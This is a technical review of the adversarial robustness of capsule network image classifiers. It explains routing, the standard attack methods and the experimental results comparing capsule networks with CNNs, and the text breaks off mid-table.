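# Adversarial Robustness of Capsule Networks: What Is Known and What Must Be Tested Before Safety-Critical Use

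## Capsule networks and the attacks used to test them

A capsule network is an artificial neural network, usually an image classifier, whose basic units are small groups of neurons rather than single neurons. Each group, called a capsule, outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the presence of an entity in the image, such as a pen stroke or a whole digit, and its direction represents the entity's properties, such as position, size, slant or thickness. Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors presented the idea in 2011, but their system needed its transformation matrices as an external input. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described a network that learns those matrices from labelled images, and most later work on capsules starts from that design.

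An attacker can make an ordinary image classifier assign an image to the wrong class by changing the image so slightly that a person notices nothing. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether capsule networks share this weakness. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) reported that its capsule model withstood several attacks far better than a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of image classifier. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) used other attacks and datasets and concluded that the two types of network are about equally easy to fool. Other researchers have tried to detect attacks using the part of a capsule network that reconstructs its input. The dispute matters to anyone who would use such a network in a car or a clinic, and much of it concerns how the network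 computes its output and how each attack uses that computation.

### The idea behind capsules

A CNN slides small learned filters over an image. If an object moves two pixels to the right, the filter responses move with it. This is called equivariance, written f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), where x is the image, T the shift and f the filtering. Many CNNs then apply max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and drops its exact place. Small shifts then no longer change the output, which is called invariance and written f(T(x)) = f(x). Pooling helps with recognition but discards the spatial relations between parts. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this loss with the "Picasso problem". A picture with the eyes, nose and mouth of a face in the wrong places still has all the right parts, and typical networks often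 classify it as a face.

Capsules are designed to keep those relations. A change of viewpoint alters pixel values in complicated ways, but it alters an object's pose (its position and orientation relative to the viewer) by a simple matrix multiplication. A network can therefore store the fixed relation between a nose and a face in one matrix. Multiplying the nose's pose by that matrix predicts the face's pose, and the network can make similar predictions from a mouth and an eye. If the predictions agree, a face is probably there, because vectors with many dimensions seldom agree by accident.

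This looked promising against attackers because faking a face would require pushing many separate predictions into a new agreement, which sounds harder than raising a few filter responses. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues list making adversarial examples less effective as one of the design's desired effects, but they note that nothing forces the learned pose matrices to correspond to real geometry. The early evidence was about changes in viewpoint, not attacks. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a CNN on shifted digits until both classified about 99.2% of such digits correctly. They then tested both on digits with small random affine distortions, such as rotations and stretches, that were not in the training data. The capsule network classified 79% correctly and the CNN 66%, but the distortions had not been chosen to make a particular network fail.

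### An image's path through the 2017 network

The network Sabour and colleagues built for handwritten digits has only three layers before the reconstruction stage. Its input is a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image.

The first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer, whose 256 filters, each 9 × 9 pixels, turn the image into 256 maps of local features such as edges. It has no capsules, and there is no routing between it and the next layer, because routing depends on agreement in direction and a single number has no direction.

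A second convolution, again with 9 × 9 filters but moving two positions at a time, produces the primary capsules. There are 32 types of capsule on a 6 × 6 grid, or 1,152 capsules in total, and each outputs a vector of eight numbers. The output of primary capsule $i$ is $\mathbf{u}_i$.

Each primary capsule now makes a prediction, or vote, for each of the ten class capsules in the last layer, one per digit. The vote of capsule i for class capsule j is

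$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ is a matrix that the network learns during training. A class capsule has 16 dimensions, so the matrix turns eight numbers into sixteen. With 1,152 primary capsules and ten classes there are 11,520 votes for every image.

The total input to class capsule j is a weighted sum of its votes:

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

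The weights $c_{ij}$ are the coupling coefficients, and finding them is the job of routing. Before that, the sum needs a length that can pass for a probability. The squashing function shrinks it to below 1 and leaves its direction alone:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf{s}_j\|^2}\,\mathbf{s}_j$$

The length of the output is the square of the input's length, divided by one plus that square. Inputs of length 0.1, 1 and 3 give outputs of length about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the output of the capsule for class $j$, and the network predicts the class whose output vector is longest.

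Dynamic routing sets the coupling coefficients separately for each image. Every pair of capsules has a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the class capsules k. Each primary capsule thus has a total weight of 1 to divide among the ten classes, and what one class gains the others lose. At the start every class receives 0.1. The procedure then computes all the $\mathbf{s}_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$, measures how well each vote agrees with the resulting output by taking their scalar product, and adds the product to the score:

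$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \mathbf{v}_j \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

With the new scores it computes new weights, and so on for a set number of rounds, usually three.

For example, two primary capsules might cast two-dimensional votes for two classes, A and B. Both capsules vote (1, 0) for class A. For class B, one votes (1, 0) and the other votes (−1, 0).

All the scores are zero at first, so every weight is 0.5. The weighted sum for A is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). Its length is 1, which the squashing function turns into 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. The two votes for B cancel, so B's output has length zero. Each vote for A has an agreement (scalar product) of 0.50 with A's output (0.50, 0), so both scores for A rise from 0 to 0.50. The votes for B have an agreement of zero with B's output, so their scores stay at 0. Each capsule's new weight for A is exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + 1) = 1.649/2.649,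 or about 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for B.

With these weights, the sum for A is 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 in the first coordinate. Squashing gives 1.55/2.55, so the length of capsule A rises from 0.50 to about 0.61. The sum for B is 0.38 − 0.38, which is still zero. A third round would bring A to about 0.69. More rounds could not bring A past 0.8, because two votes of length 1 with full weight add up to 2, and the squashing function turns 2 into 0.8.

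In this example, an attacker might change the image to reverse one of the two votes for A. A's votes would then cancel too, and routing would have no agreement to strengthen. Researchers later built an attack that targets the votes directly.

According to *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), a more recent account of the same algorithm, the iterations run at test time as well as in training. Most of the attacks below require the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and computing it therefore means differentiating through all of the iterations.

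Routing adds little measurable accuracy on single handwritten digits. Sabour and colleagues report an error of 0.25% with three rounds of routing and 0.29% with one, a difference of four images in the test set of 10,000. Without the reconstruction stage, the errors are 0.35% and 0.34%. Routing clearly helps on pairs of overlapping digits, where the error is 5.2% with three rounds and 7.5% with one. Sabour and colleagues chose three rounds because further rounds barely changed the scores and tended to overfit the training data.

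For training, each class capsule has its own margin loss:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\ 0.9 - \|\mathbf{v}_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1 - T_k)\max(0,\ \|\mathbf{v}_k\| - 0.1)^2$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if the image shows class k and 0 if not. The loss penalizes the capsule of a class in the image when its length is below 0.9, and any other class capsule when its length is above 0.1. Because each class has a separate term, two class capsules can be long at once, which is necessary for recognizing overlapping digits.

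The last part is the reconstruction network, three fully connected layers trained to reconstruct the input from the class capsules. During training it receives the 16 numbers of the correct class capsule, with all other class capsules set to zero. The training procedure adds the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels to the loss, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the classification loss. This pushes the class capsule to encode how the digit looks as well as whether it is present. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 numbers and ran the reconstruction again, the digit changed in stroke thickness, skew or width, or in a detail such as the size of the loop of a 6. The distance between an input and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, which later work used to detect attacked images.

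### Later designs

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from capsule networks that depart from this design. EM routing, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each capsule a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate number for the probability that the entity is present, instead of encoding that probability in the length of a vector. It treats the votes for a higher capsule as points in a cluster, fits a Gaussian distribution to them with the expectation-maximization algorithm, and activates the capsule strongly if the cluster is tight. Hinton and colleagues replaced the older measure of agreement because it barely distinguishes a good match from a very good one. Self-routing, which Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019) introduced in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, does not use agreement. Each capsule has its own small one-layer network, which computes the routing weights from the capsule's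 pose in a single pass, whatever the other capsules predict. DeepCaps was designed to make capsule networks deeper. Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues (2019) explain in *DeepCaps* that simply stacking fully connected capsule layers makes the coupling coefficients very small and stalls training in the middle layers. Their network has 16 convolutional capsule layers and one fully connected one, with skip connections that carry signals past intermediate layers. A three-dimensional convolution produces one joint vote from a block of neighbouring capsules, and the early layers run a single round of routing to save computation.

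Hybrids of CNNs and capsule networks are also common. Hahn and colleagues kept nearly all of ResNet-20, a well-known CNN, and replaced only its last two layers with capsule layers. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, likewise took their primary capsules from the larger ResNet-18. A result for "a capsule network" can therefore concern a CNN with capsules as its last layers, which shares most of its computation with the CNN it is compared with.

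### Adversarial examples and threat models

Suppose a network M classifies an image x correctly. An adversarial example is an image x′ = x + δ that looks the same as x to a person but that M misclassifies. The term δ is called the perturbation. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) defines adversarial examples similarly. Because no formula captures "looks the same", researchers limit the size of δ instead. This limit is called the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε).

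A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and a budget in this norm lets the attacker concentrate much of the change in a few pixels. Gu and colleagues, for instance, allow either 0.031 in L∞ or 1.0 in L2 on small colour photographs with values from 0 to 1. The L∞ budget is about 8 of the 255 steps of an ordinary image file. The two budgets are not interchangeable, since moving each of a photograph's 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, well over the L2 budget. The same L2 budget also allows different changes per value on different datasets. A length of 1.0 spread evenly is 0.018 per value on the colour photographs and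 0.036 on a greyscale digit of 784 pixels.

A threat model describes what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do neither and must rely on the model's outputs for queries or on examples made for another model. Adversarial examples transfer when they also fool a model they were not made for. Hinton and colleagues tested transfer by making examples on a CNN and feeding them to their capsule network. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker picked. For example, an untargeted attack on a traffic-sign reader might make it classify a stop sign as any other sign, while a targeted attack might make it classify the stop sign specifically as a speed limit.

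### Attacks within a fixed budget

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. The attacker computes how the loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower, responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

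Here f(x) is the network's output, y the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget could raise it further, since each pixel value contributes ε times the size of its slope. With 3,072 values, an average slope size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.031, the loss would rise by about 4.8, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from near certainty to under 1%. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

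Hinton and colleagues chose FGSM for their test because it has only one setting, ε, and discards the size of the gradient, which can differ greatly between a capsule network and a CNN. However, FGSM takes a single straight step. Because real loss functions are curved, the direction that is best at x may be poor a short distance away.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small steps in place of one large one and recomputes the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in the same way:

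$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. For an L∞ budget, clipping limits each component of δ to between −ε and ε, which keeps the perturbed image within the permitted region. PGD usually starts from a random point in that region, whereas BIM starts from the original image. The two attacks are otherwise nearly identical if they use the same loss, step size and number of steps.

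All three methods rely on the gradient, so they can miss a nearby adversarial example when the gradient is zero or misleading. Iteration also takes more computation on a capsule network than on a CNN, because each step of PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through every round of routing.

Papers also differ, less visibly, in how they compute the attack's loss. Attacks on CNNs use logits, the raw class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A capsule network has only the lengths of its class capsules, so researchers must convert these into logits. Gu and colleagues take the logarithm of each length. Michels and colleagues use arctanh(2F − 1), where F is the length, which equals half the logarithm of F/(1 − F). These formulas behave differently when the network is confident. At a length of 0.95, the logit changes about 1 unit per unit of length with the first formula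 and about 10 with the second. Two papers can therefore run an attack of the same name on the same network but use different gradients.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

Other attacks have no fixed budget. They keep going until the network errs, and try to make δ as short as possible.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner put the search as an optimization problem with two terms. In the version that Marchisio and colleagues give, the attacker minimizes

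$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\big)$$

where Z stands for the logits and t for the target class. The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second compares the strongest rival class with the target: it shrinks as the target catches up and overtakes, and stops shrinking once the target leads by κ, a margin of confidence that the attacker sets in advance. The constant c balances the two. Michels and colleagues find it by binary search, looking for the smallest value that still yields an adversarial example. To keep the pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which cannot leave that range, and optimizes over w. The Carlini-Wagner attack is white-box and, in this form, targeted. It is slower than FGSM, but it adapts its path to the model over many steps, and for that reason researchers treat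 it as one of the strong standard attacks.

DeepFool, by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a white-box, untargeted attack. If a classifier is linear, flat boundaries separate its classes, and the shortest path to a wrong answer is the perpendicular to the nearest boundary, which the attacker can compute exactly. A neural network is not linear, so the attacker replaces it with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the perpendicular step, and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. Michels and colleagues limited the length of each step because that gave better results.

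The boundary attack needs no gradients, only the model's final decision on each image the attacker submits. It starts with a perturbation of random noise large enough that the model misclassifies the image. The attacker then takes a random walk along the decision boundary, staying on the misclassified side while trying to get closer to the original image. Two parameters control the size of each step and how far it moves toward the original, and the attacker adjusts them during the attack. The boundary attack is useful for checking white-box results, since it should still succeed against a network that looks robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

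A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many images. To build one with FGSM, Michels and colleagues take a batch of images that the network still classifies correctly with the current δ added, compute an FGSM perturbation for each image, add the average to δ, and repeat until accuracy over the images falls below 50%. The result is much larger than a perturbation made for a single image. Michels and colleagues say that people can see it, but they describe the perturbations from the other three attacks as invisible to the human eye.

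### How researchers score an attack

The natural score for an attack with a fixed budget is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. Researchers usually plot it against ε. It can never exceed the accuracy on clean images, but it can fall below random guessing because the attacker steers the network away from the right answer. For targeted attacks, researchers report the fooling rate, the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

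If perturbations can be any size, robust accuracy is useless because an attacker can eventually reduce any network's accuracy to zero. Researchers instead measure the average size of the successful perturbations, and a larger average counts as more robust. Michels and colleagues compare average Euclidean lengths, using 1,000 images each for DeepFool and the boundary attack and 500 for Carlini-Wagner. Marchisio and colleagues use both measures. They report accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets for PGD, and the average distortion on 500 images together with the fooling rate for Carlini-Wagner.

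The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose that fooling network P on three images takes perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, and that fooling network Q on the same images takes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. P looks more robust because its average is larger, 1.2 against 0.7, but that average is high only because one image needs a perturbation of 3.0. At a budget of 0.5, P classifies only one of the three images correctly, while Q classifies all three correctly. An engineer who knows how large a disturbance to expect would want the accuracy at a fixed budget, measured for more than one budget.

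Both scores can make a network look more robust than it is, especially when the attack is weak. An attack may fail on an image even though an adversarial perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. When an attack succeeds, the perturbation it finds may be larger than the smallest one that would work.

### The datasets

The images in these experiments are small and the classes few. Sabour and colleagues observed that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, including the background, and blamed varied backgrounds for their poorer result on CIFAR-10: 10.6% errors, even with seven networks combined. Six datasets recur:

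- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST: ten kinds of clothing and accessories, in the same format as MNIST.
- SVHN: colour photographs of digits from house numbers, with 73,257 images in its smaller training set.
- GTSRB: photographs of German traffic signs, the only one of the six that comes from a safety-critical task.
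- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, often against busy backgrounds.
- smallNORB: 48,600 stereo pairs of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes, taken from set angles and under set lighting so that shape alone tells the classes apart.

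## The case that capsule networks resist attacks better

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) described the idea that capsule networks are more robust than CNNs as "widely believed", but disputed it in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. Michels and colleagues had reported contrary results two years earlier. Supporters of the idea have an argument about how routing works and a series of experiments, mostly from 2018 to 2023. Most of the experiments favour capsule networks, but not all of them support the argument about routing.

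### Why agreement should help

A neuron in an ordinary network compares one incoming vector with one learned weight vector, so an attacker can raise its response by nudging the inputs toward the weights. Hinton and colleagues point out that a capsule instead compares many incoming predictions with one another. To get an aeroplane classified as a truck, an attacker therefore has to make many detected parts vote for a truck in the same position and orientation.

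In EM routing the penalty for disagreement is explicit. A higher-level capsule j has the activation

$$a_j = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\lambda\Big(\beta_a - R_j\sum_{h=1}^{16}\big(\beta_u + \ln \sigma_j^h\big)\Big)\Big)$$

where $R_j$ is the total weight of the votes that routing assigns to the capsule and $\sigma_j^h$ is the standard deviation of those votes in dimension h. There are 16 dimensions because a pose is a 4 × 4 matrix. The network learns $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$ in training, and λ follows a fixed schedule. If the spread of the votes doubles in every dimension, the sum grows by 16 × ln 2, or about 11.1. With λ and $R_j$ both equal to 1, that divides the odds of activation by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A loose cluster of votes therefore counts for very little next to a tight one.

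Hahn and colleagues describe this property as a noise filter. A small perturbation disturbs some capsules more than others. Routing by agreement gives less weight to votes far from the consensus and suppresses class capsules whose votes are scattered, whereas a CNN has no step that separates noisy channels from clean ones.

They give a second reason that does not depend on agreement. Capsules specialize in different parts of the feature space, so a layer of them works like an ensemble, a group of weak predictors whose errors partly cancel when averaged. Averaging 32 independent errors of equal size would shrink the typical error by a factor of about 5.7 (the square root of 32). But an attacker's perturbation is not random and may push many capsules in the same direction.

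That objection applies to agreement too. Unrelated votes in 16 dimensions almost never coincide by chance, but a white-box attacker does not rely on chance. The gradient gives the combined effect of each pixel on all the votes, and a single change to the image can shift many of them together. If agreement is what protects a capsule network, it should also protect better against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. A targeted attack must build agreement on a chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack may only need to scatter the votes for the right class until the capsule of some other class is longer, which looks easier.

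### White-box tests with gradient-sign attacks

Hinton and colleagues published the first evidence in 2018. They trained an EM-routing network on 32 × 32 crops from smallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs in five classes. The network had 310,000 parameters and misclassified 1.8% of the test images. Their baseline CNN, whose layout they chose after an extensive search, had two convolutional layers with max-pooling and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. It had 4.2 million parameters and misclassified 5.2% of the test images.

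Hinton and colleagues attacked both networks with untargeted and targeted FGSM, averaging the targeted attack's success rate over all five possible target classes. A small ε lowered the CNN's accuracy much more than the capsule network's. Under the untargeted attack, the CNN's accuracy fell well below 20%, the level of random guessing, with an ε as small as 0.2, while the capsule network's never fell below 20% at any ε they tried. This fits the expectation from the agreement argument that FGSM could break up the votes for the right class but would not systematically gather votes for a wrong one. BIM gave the same ranking, and they again describe the capsule network as much more robust.

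Part of the gap at small ε may come from the capsule network's higher accuracy on clean images, since the attacks used fully trained networks. Hinton and colleagues removed that advantage in a separate experiment on viewpoints by stopping the capsule network's training when its error on familiar camera angles matched the CNN's 3.7%. On new angles, the capsule network then misclassified 13.5% of images and the CNN 20%. The researchers did not report a matched comparison for the attacks. But a difference of 3.4 points on clean images could hardly explain why only one of the networks fell below chance.

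Hinton and colleagues also considered whether bad gradients explained the attack's weaker results. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had shown in 2017 that numerical instability can make a network look robust when its gradients have all but vanished. The capsule network's gradients contained a smaller share of zeros than the CNN's and were about 100 times smaller, compared with a factor of 10¹⁶ in Brendel and Bethge's case. FGSM also ignores the size of a gradient. This rules out the crudest failure, in which gradients nearly vanish, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a poor direction. Whether the attacks of these years were strong enough to find the adversarial examples is a separate dispute.

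The two networks in this experiment differed in almost everything, so it is hard to attribute the result to the capsules in particular. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues designed a closer comparison, in which all the networks shared the convolutional layers of ResNet-20 and differed only in the last layers. One CNN kept the usual average pooling and fully connected layer. A second CNN replaced the pooling with an extra convolutional layer, to test whether more parameters alone would help. The capsule versions ended in dynamic routing, EM routing or self-routing.

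The second CNN and the self-routing network each have 0.9 million parameters and use 61 and 62 million arithmetic operations per image, respectively. The second CNN misclassified 10.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the self-routing network 8.2%, and the CNN with the usual ending 7.9%. Hahn and colleagues attacked only images that the network in question classified correctly, so these differences in clean error rates could not distort the result. They used targeted and untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and trained every network with five random seeds.

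Both CNNs were significantly more vulnerable than the capsule networks to both forms of the attack. This is better evidence for capsules than the 2018 result, because the networks shared most of their computation. But the most robust network was the self-routing one, which does not use agreement. Adding capsules to each layer made it more robust, as one would expect if the protection came from averaging. With dynamic or EM routing, adding capsules often reduced robustness, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of clustering votes when many of them are noisy. They concluded that capsule networks may not need routing by agreement to be robust. Their experiment supports the claim that capsule networks resist FGSM better, but weakens the usual explanation for it.

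### Attacks without access to the gradients

If a capsule network really tolerates small perturbations, it should also tolerate those made to attack another network. Hinton and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples generated from a CNN, and the capsule network did not do noticeably better than a second CNN. Of the results in their paper, this one counts most against their case for capsule networks, because the advantage disappeared when the perturbations did not depend on the capsule network's gradients.

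A group at TU Wien and the Politecnico di Torino built a black-box attack of a different kind and tried it on traffic signs. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, compared a capsule network with two CNNs. The journal version, by Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023), in *SeVuc*, added DeepCaps and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Their attacker can submit images and read off the probability of every class. The attack is targeted, and tries to raise

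$$\mathrm{GAP} = P(\text{target}) - \max_{\text{other classes}} P$$

above zero while keeping the changes hard to see. People notice a changed pixel less where the surrounding pixels vary a lot, so the attacker measures visibility as

$$D = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\delta_{ij}}{SD(x_{ij})}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the size of the change to a pixel, and $SD(x_{ij})$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values around it. The attacker also limits D to a value meant to represent the largest change a viewer would tolerate.

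In each round of the attack, the attacker picks the 100 values with the highest standard deviation in each of the three colour channels. The attacker tries a small increase and a small decrease to each value and notes which improves the gap more. The value's priority is that improvement multiplied by its standard deviation. The attacker then changes the 20 values with the highest priority by 10% of the image's maximum pixel value and starts the next round from the new image. Each round takes 600 queries because the attacker tries both directions for 300 values. The rounds continue until D passes the limit.

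The three-layer capsule network for traffic signs classified 97.6% of the clean GTSRB test images correctly, compared with 91.3% for the five-layer LeNet and 97.7% for the nine-layer VGGNet. On CIFAR-10, DeepCaps reached 91.52% and ResNet20 reached 91.48%. Marchisio and colleagues describe the attack on four images. In the main comparison, the target is always the class that the network ranks second.

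| Image and limit on D | Network | Misclassified after | Limit passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h sign, 520 | Capsule network | 13 rounds | 16 rounds |
| | LeNet | 6 rounds | 13 rounds |
| | VGGNet | 9 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Children-crossing sign, 250 | Capsule network | 21 rounds | 5 rounds |
| | VGGNet | more than 2 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Truck, 520 | DeepCaps | 6 rounds | 11 rounds |
| | ResNet20 | 5 rounds | 8 rounds |
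| Bird, 450 | DeepCaps | 14 rounds | 9 rounds |
| | ResNet20 | 9 rounds | 9 rounds |

Marchisio and colleagues conclude from these runs that the capsule network is more robust than LeNet and slightly less robust than VGGNet, and that DeepCaps is more robust than ResNet20. LeNet has no result for the second sign because it misclassified the clean image, so its comparison with the capsule network rests on one image. On the truck, DeepCaps and ResNet20 both failed within the limit, DeepCaps one round later. The bird is the only image on which just one of these two networks stayed correct up to the limit.

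The comparison with VGGNet may understate the capsule network's robustness. VGGNet misclassified the speed-limit sign after 9 rounds, and the capsule network after 13. VGGNet was still rated more robust because its D passed 520 after only 3 rounds, so the changes counted as visible long before they caused an error. But D rose by more than 170 per round for VGGNet and by roughly 30 to 40 for the capsule network and LeNet, even though every round alters 20 values by the same amount and the pool of candidates depends on the image, not the network. Different preparation of the input images could explain this difference, and in that case a limit of 520 would not mean the same thing for all three networks.

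Marchisio and colleagues also consider it a serious issue that the capsule network's class probabilities are so close together. The network gave the speed-limit sign a probability of 0.037 and the runner-up, a double-curve sign, 0.030, while VGGNet gave its first choice 0.976. The closeness seems to come from how the probabilities are calculated. If they come from a softmax over 43 capsule lengths, each between 0 and 1, none of them can exceed e/(e + 42), or about 0.061. In that case, the two classes differed by about 0.22 in capsule length, which is a sizable gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

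The choice of target also mattered. When the attacker aimed for the capsule network's fifth-ranked class on the speed-limit sign, a warning of ice and snow, D exceeded its limit after 12 rounds and the network still classified the sign correctly. The networks also faced different tasks because their second-ranked classes differed. Depending on the network, the attacker had to turn a 120 km/h sign into a double curve, 100 km/h or 30 km/h. Four images with different targets illustrate how the attack works but don't show which network resists it best, least of all for use in cars, the application Marchisio and colleagues had in mind.

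### The RobCaps comparison

Some of the same researchers produced a much broader test in 2023. In *RobCaps*, Marchisio and colleagues compared four networks on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10:

- ShallowCaps, their name for the original three-layer design of 2017.
- DeepCaps, which is deeper but has fewer parameters than ShallowCaps.
- ResNet20, which is deeper than DeepCaps and has fewer parameters again.
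- A plain CNN of the same depth as DeepCaps, with ordinary convolutions and batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's outputs) in place of capsules and squashing, and an ordinary fully connected layer at the end.

All four networks used the same data augmentation and training settings, but their losses differed. The capsule networks were trained with margin loss and a reconstruction network, and the CNNs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Marchisio and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 pixels, as the designers of DeepCaps had done. They left ShallowCaps out of the attacks on CIFAR-10 because it classified only 77.3% of the clean images correctly.

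They first ran PGD with increasing budgets. Their key results compare the robust accuracy of DeepCaps and ResNet20 at one budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | PGD budget ε | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

DeepCaps has a large advantage on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the two datasets closer to practical use. The plain CNN also did worse than DeepCaps at every attack budget on both. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the CNN's layout follows that of DeepCaps, although the two networks differ in loss, squashing and reconstruction network as well as in capsules.

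The ranking reverses on MNIST's handwritten digits, and by a wider margin than on either of the other datasets. Marchisio and colleagues explain that a deep CNN generalizes very well on a simple dataset, while the advantage of capsules appears on complex ones. This may account for ResNet20's 87% accuracy, but it does not explain why DeepCaps drops to 1.2%, far below the 10% of random guessing. Capsules themselves do not seem to be the cause, since ShallowCaps stayed close to ResNet20 on MNIST and overtook it at an ε of about 0.065. Added depth did not help here, since ShallowCaps was also more robust than DeepCaps under PGD.

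The small attack budgets also make the good results less reassuring. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 lets an attacker change each value by little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. At that budget, DeepCaps' accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already fallen from 91.5% to 37.5%. It did much better than ResNet20, but such small changes were still enough to make it misclassify most images.

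The second attack was Carlini-Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. For each network, Marchisio and colleagues report the average L2 distortion over 500 test images and the fooling rate, shown here in that order.

| Dataset | ShallowCaps | DeepCaps | Plain CNN | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59, 98.6% | 1.24, 86.8% | 0.95, 100% | 0.94, 100% |
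| GTSRB | 1.31, 100% | 1.16, 98.8% | 0.59, 100% | 0.34, 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | not tested | 0.34, 100% | 0.23, 100% | 0.12, 100% |

The Carlini-Wagner results are the most consistent evidence that capsule networks resist attacks better. On all three datasets, the attack needed larger perturbations against the capsule networks than against the CNNs, and on GTSRB it needed more than three times as much for DeepCaps as for ResNet20. Even on MNIST, where PGD reduced DeepCaps to nearly zero accuracy, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed against it on about one image in eight and needed more distortion than against either CNN. The two attacks therefore rank DeepCaps and ResNet20 in opposite orders on MNIST, so a claim that one is more robust there is unclear unless it names the attack. The ranking of the two capsule networks on MNIST also depends on the measure, since DeepCaps has the lower fooling rate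 but ShallowCaps has the higher distortion.

Marchisio and colleagues limited the attack to 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. A longer search might have fooled DeepCaps on more of the digits or found smaller perturbations. The distortions on CIFAR-10 are also tiny for every network. An enlarged colour image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. If the distances refer to that image with values from 0 to 1, the DeepCaps distortion of 0.34, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.003, or 0.8 of a step in an 8-bit image file. For ResNet20 the corresponding change is about 0.3 of a step. Nobody would see either change, even though DeepCaps required nearly three times as much distortion.

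The results of transfer attacks between DeepCaps and ResNet20 varied by dataset. With PGD on MNIST, examples made for ResNet20 harmed DeepCaps more than DeepCaps examples harmed ResNet20, but on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, DeepCaps withstood the other network's examples better. On each dataset, the two networks ranked the same way under white-box attacks. The GTSRB and CIFAR-10 results are more favorable to capsule networks than the 2018 result, in which the capsule network had no noticeable advantage against examples from a CNN.

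Carlini-Wagner examples hardly transferred. The figures below are the receiving network's accuracies, so a higher number means fewer examples worked.

| Dataset | ResNet20, on examples made for DeepCaps | DeepCaps, on examples made for ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 97.8% |
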